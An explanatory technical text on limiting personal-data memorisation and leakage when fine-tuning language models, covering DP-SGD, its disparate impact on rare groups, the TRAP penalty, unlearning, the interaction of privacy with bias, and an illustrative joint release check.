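Masking some people's details can also protect other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same text with varying numbers of email addresses inserted, each appearing once. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Adding more addresses also made the ones included in every version easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

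But removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses they had extracted and fine-tuned again from the original model, the same prompts produced new addresses. They needed four rounds before no more appeared. Retraining without deleting anything revealed fewer new addresses, so chance alone does not explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to extractable. If an applicant asks the company to delete her biography and it retrains the model, it should test again whether the model leaks the other applicants' data.

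Duplicates are worth removing too, since repetition can increase memorisation and weakens the guarantee from differential privacy.

### Fewer passes and fewer trained weights

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) measured when memorisation appears during fine-tuning. One of its three datasets resembles our company's files and consists of invented dossiers on job applicants, with notes, emails and interview transcripts. The models learned to copy each applicant's email address, phone number and postal address from the dossier. The researchers then asked for the same details without providing the dossier, so a model could supply them only from memory.

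Teams often stop training when the loss on held-out examples is lowest. Memorisation kept rising after that point, until roughly ten times as many passes through the data, and then levelled off, so stopping at the lowest held-out loss avoided much of it. Small datasets and high learning rates (larger training steps) increased memorisation. Model size had no consistent effect if training stopped at that point.

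Early stopping helps rare cases least. In a set of 2,000 dossiers, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues replaced as few as 1 per cent of the questions with one about the applicant's favourite number. The answer was a random number that did not appear in the dossier, so the model could learn these 20 answers only by memorising them. When the model trained on those 20 examples alone, held-out loss was lowest after one pass. In the mixture, the ordinary dossiers kept the overall loss falling for several more passes, and the model memorised the 20 numbers far more strongly. The roughly eleven rappers in our company's dataset could be memorised in a similar way, because the common occupations largely determine when training stops.

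Memorisation also depends on whether the model can learn a pattern. In another test, a hidden rule determined the answer from the dossier. The model learned an easy rule and memorised almost nothing by the stopping point, but it memorised individual answers when the rules were harder. Wrong labels fit no pattern, so the company should correct mislabelled biographies before training.

Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, reduces leakage less reliably. LoRA worked well on a collection of student essays, but on clinical cases it reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when the model also lost most of what it had learned from fine-tuning.

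### How private training works

Private training adds noise while the model learns. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out. It relies on gradients. An example's gradient has one number for each trained weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Each training step goes as follows:

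1. Choose a random group of examples, including each one with probability *q*.
2. Calculate the gradient *g* of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by replacing *g* with *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*C*).
4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the expected group size and adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
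6. Record the privacy cost of the step.

With *C* = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). Each biography can then change the total by at most 1, and the noise hides whether any one biography contributed.

The last step matters because every use of the data adds to ε. Abadi and colleagues introduced a tighter bound on the total. With *q* = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, whereas the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training.

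Training on a smaller dataset requires more noise for the same ε. The noise σ has to grow roughly in proportion to *q*√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps. One pass takes 1/*q* steps, so for *E* passes *q*√*T* equals √(*qE*). If the company uses 3,000 biographies instead of 48,000, with the same group size and number of passes, *q* is 16 times as large and it needs about 4 times as much noise. It can reduce the noise it needs by making fewer passes.

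Training fewer weights also helps because private training adds noise to every trained weight. The noise vector's length is about σ*C*√*d* for *d* weights, so it is about 76 times as long when fine-tuning all 125 million weights of RoBERTa-base as when training only the 21,500 weights of the head. But Wu (2026) notes in *DP-SelFT* that a substantial performance gap remains even when teams combine private training with adapters such as LoRA.

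### Why a rare group can lose more

A model makes larger errors on examples it has rarely seen, and larger errors usually produce longer gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this on images of handwritten digits. Early in training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for a digit they had made rare and below 3 for the common digits.

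Suppose a training group contains 18 male surgeons with gradients of length 3 and 2 female surgeons with gradients of length 12. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the gradients within each gender point the same way. With *C* = 1 and σ = 4:

| | 18 men | 2 women |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gradient before clipping | 54 | 24 |
| Combined gradient after clipping | 18 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the noise in that direction | 4 | 4 |

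Clipping cuts the men's contribution to a third of its original size and the women's to a twelfth. The men's contribution is then still more than four times the size of the noise, while the women's is half the size of the noise.

In the digit experiment, the rare class had 500 images and most others had about 6,000. A model trained in the ordinary way recognised 97 per cent of the rare digit's images and 99 per cent of a common digit's. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the rare digit to 93 per cent. Using both lowered it to 77 per cent, while accuracy on the common digit fell only to 98 per cent. Longer training did not close the gap and used up more of the privacy budget.

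The smallest group does not always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found in one experiment that accuracy fell 68 points for a rare class and 7 for common ones, but it found no consistent extra loss for the minority on two sets of census records. The length of a group's gradients may matter more than its size, and *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) cites research that links the harm to longer gradients.

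A lower clipping limit *C* clips more but needs less noise. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that lowering the limit can delay the point at which noise widens the gap. Our company could try several limits, but each trial would add to the total privacy loss. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this loss accumulates over repeated analyses of the same data.

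Giving female surgeons more weight does not easily solve the problem. If the company multiplies their gradients before clipping, clipping cancels the increase. If it multiplies them afterwards, each woman can move the total by more than *C*, and the promised ε no longer holds for her. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say this is why teams cannot directly combine reweighting or oversampling with DP-SGD.

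### Records outside the guarantee

Private fine-tuning protects our company's applicants, but it doesn't protect the people in the pretraining text or those whose posts or biographies the developer used for debiasing.

Later training can also make earlier records easier to extract, even when nobody intended it. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an email address seen earlier in fine-tuning became extractable only after further training on other text. When they removed text that shared names with those addresses and repeated the later training, all but 10 cases disappeared. They tested stages of a single fine-tuning run, so the evidence about pretraining data is indirect, but they recommend that privacy audits cover everything a model has trained on.

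A team can start from a privately pretrained model. According to *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026), the only publicly available language model of this kind in May 2026 was VaultGemma-1B, with ε = 2. Debiasing it on real people's posts without private training would still leave those people unprotected.

### A penalty in place of noise

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective remedy, called TRAP. The team splits its data at random into two halves and trains a reference model on one. It then trains the model it will release on the other half, adding a penalty whenever that model is much more confident than the reference. For each word or part of a word, the training loss is

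−ln *p* + *w* × max(0, ln *p* − ln *r* − τ)

where *p* is the probability from the model in training and *r* the one from the reference. The threshold τ is usually zero, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty.

If a pattern appears in both halves, such as the link between "ward" and "nurse", both models learn it and the penalty stays small. An applicant's phone number appears in only one half. If the model gives the number's next digits a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives them 0.01, the excess is ln 50, or about 3.9. With *w* = 1, the penalty cancels the pressure to learn those digits, and a larger *w* reverses that pressure, without anyone having to mark which details are private.

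On the job-applicant dossiers with 20 random numbers, TRAP reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model and barely increased held-out loss. Private training came close to that level only when its loss was several times the ordinary loss. Most common regularisers made little difference.

TRAP offers no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. It also trains the released model on half of the data, which would leave our company with about 1,500 biographies, five or six of them about rappers. A genuine pattern among a few rappers in one half might be missing from the other, so the penalty could treat it as memorisation. The researchers measured performance by loss, not by error rates across social groups, so our company would have to run its own tests of the effect on bias.

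### Unlearning and preference training

A team can also reduce leakage after fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, unlearning and preference training, with private training and a regulariser, using the hospital discharge summaries. Their unlearning method lowers the probability that the model assigns to listed names. Preference training shows the model pairs of texts and rewards it for preferring the one with personal details masked. The regulariser discourages the model from learning listed names during fine-tuning.

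The table shows how many patients' names the models completed correctly when given the preceding text and the name's first letter, with the number of different names in brackets. The smaller model's figures are averages over several runs, and the larger model's come from a single run.

| Method | Llama with 1 billion weights | Llama with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 (14.0) | 48 (29) |
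| Private training | 27.3 (13.0) | 50 (29) |
| Unlearning | 29.0 (13.8) | 51 (22) |
| Preference training | 31.0 (13.0) | 3 (3) |

Private training cut the smaller model's correct completions by 40 per cent, but the number of different names fell only from 14 to 13. It did best on the looser count, which accepts any name from the dataset. Szep and colleagues report that it reduced this count by over 60 per cent, more than any of the other three methods. In their averages, the reduction was 79 per cent without the first letter as a clue and 29 per cent with it.

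Private training lost its advantage when the attacker could try each prompt 32 times. In one run, the privately trained model gave 1,109 correct names, compared with 849 after ordinary fine-tuning and 733 after preference training. The regulariser did badly in its only reported run on these summaries, with 6,841 correct completions in the first-letter test.

Szep and colleagues say that private training is unstable and that its results differ substantially between runs. But they also call it the most stable of the methods, and their repeated runs show little variation in task performance. The difficulty may be finding settings that work, since they report that private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training.

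Their test on sorting synthetic financial documents into 52 categories is closer to our company's task. Private training with ε = 6 lowered accuracy from 87 to 75 per cent, while the number of names extracted fell only from 3,601 to 3,563. The untuned model already produced 3,402, so fine-tuning had added little leakage to remove.

Unlearning and preference training both need a list of personal details. If a masking tool produces that list and misses more names from one ethnic group, both methods will protect that group less. Szep and colleagues did not measure social bias, so a team that uses either method on a debiased model has to test for bias again.

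### What private training does to bias

In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the last layers of BERT with differential privacy to detect toxic comments, using ε from 0.5 to 9. They measured AUC separately for comments that mentioned each of six groups. At the strictest privacy setting (ε = 0.5), AUC and two related measures were 4 to 11 points worse for several groups. They count this as an increase in bias.

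Much of this was a general loss of quality. On the larger dataset, AUC fell by 7.4 points overall, by 9.7 for comments about men and by 0.8 for comments about transgender people. The AUC gap between comments about white and Asian people widened from 8.9 to 13.6 points, but the gap between comments about men and transgender people narrowed from 9.8 to 1.0.

Equalised odds often improved because the models missed more toxic comments about every group, which made the groups' recognition rates more alike. If those rates fall from 80 to 40 per cent for one group and from 60 to 30 per cent for another, the gap halves although both groups are worse off. A limit on the gap therefore needs a minimum recognition rate alongside it.

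Private fine-tuning increased bias in a small generative model. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) compared the toxicity of text that DistilGPT2 wrote about women and men. The difference was 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.052 and 0.087 after private fine-tuning. Of the three privacy settings, the strictest produced the smallest difference, so these figures do not show that bias increases with privacy. Text with many female words also had larger gradients, which fits the clipping explanation.

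Adding gender-swapped copies of the training text reduced the increase. If our company tries this, it should clip each biography and its swapped copy together as one example, because both describe the same applicant.

Tenorio and colleagues studied private pretraining instead. They compared VaultGemma with two ordinary models on tests that score sentences, where 50 is neutral:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
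|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 62.62 | 64.36 | 66.57 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.04 | 62.96 | 64.34 |
| WinoBias, grammar does not settle the answer | 50.25 | 58.84 | 62.12 |
| WinoBias, grammar settles the answer | 61.62 | 61.36 | 61.87 |

VaultGemma was less biased on the first three tasks, but not on all the others. When the models completed texts, VaultGemma had the smallest gender gap on one measure of regard (0.75 points, against 5.36 and 3.98) but the largest on a measure of sentiment (2.15, against 0.40 and 0.42). On question answering and most of the tests with tables of personal records, the models performed close to chance, so those results are weak evidence about bias. Neither ordinary model matches VaultGemma exactly, so differences in size or training data may explain some of these results.

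Sentence scoring measures bias in a model's probabilities, but users see only its outputs. Suppose a classifier gives a female surgeon's biography a probability of 0.45 for "nurse" and 0.40 for "surgeon". If a treatment changes these to 0.43 and 0.42, the difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1, but the classifier still labels her a nurse. A slightly larger change would reverse the decision. When a model generates text, selecting words adds another step between probabilities and outputs.

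### A joint release check

The company should measure both bias and leakage on the same final checkpoint, because finding that one checkpoint is fair and another is private doesn't show that either is both. It should set its limits before it sees any results and report every measure by group.

Suppose it trains on 1,000 men's and 1,000 women's biographies and holds out 500 of each. It runs a membership attack at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the held-out people in each group, so random guessing at that rate would find about 1 per cent of the members. It measures recognition on 1,000 male and 1,000 female surgeons from *Bias in Bios* who were not in the debiasing data. All three candidates start from the same debiased model. The results are invented. The figures in brackets are the less favourable end of the 95 per cent interval, which has to meet the limit.

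| Measure | Limit | A: ordinary fine-tuning | B: names masked, early stopping | C: as B, with private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons recognised | At least 75% | 85% (83) | 83% (81) | 62% (59) |
| Female surgeons recognised | At least 75% | 81% (79) | 79% (76) | 59% (56) |
| True-positive-rate gap | At most 8 points | 4 (7) | 4 (7) | 3 (7) |
| Male members found | At most 4% | 1.2% (2) | 1.1% (2) | 1.0% (2) |
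| Female members found | At most 4% | 4.6% (6) | 2.0% (3) | 1.2% (2) |

The company should choose B. Candidate A exposes too many women, although it would have passed on the pooled figure of 2.9 per cent (upper end 3.7). C leaks least and has the smallest gap, but it misses about two in five surgeons of either gender. If the company had promised its applicants a formal guarantee, however, it would have to improve C or delay the release, because B cannot provide one.

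This decision covers bias in one occupation and an outsider's attack on the applicants' records. The company should repeat the bias test for its other common occupations and run the attack on the debiasing records too, if the developer will supply some. If the model is generative, the company should also run extraction tests and check how the model handles personal details in use.

The company should repeat the whole check after any later change to the model, including retraining after a deletion request, adding new biographies or applying unlearning. If it keeps adjusting the model until one version passes, that version may have passed by luck, so the company should confirm the result on people who were not in the earlier tests.
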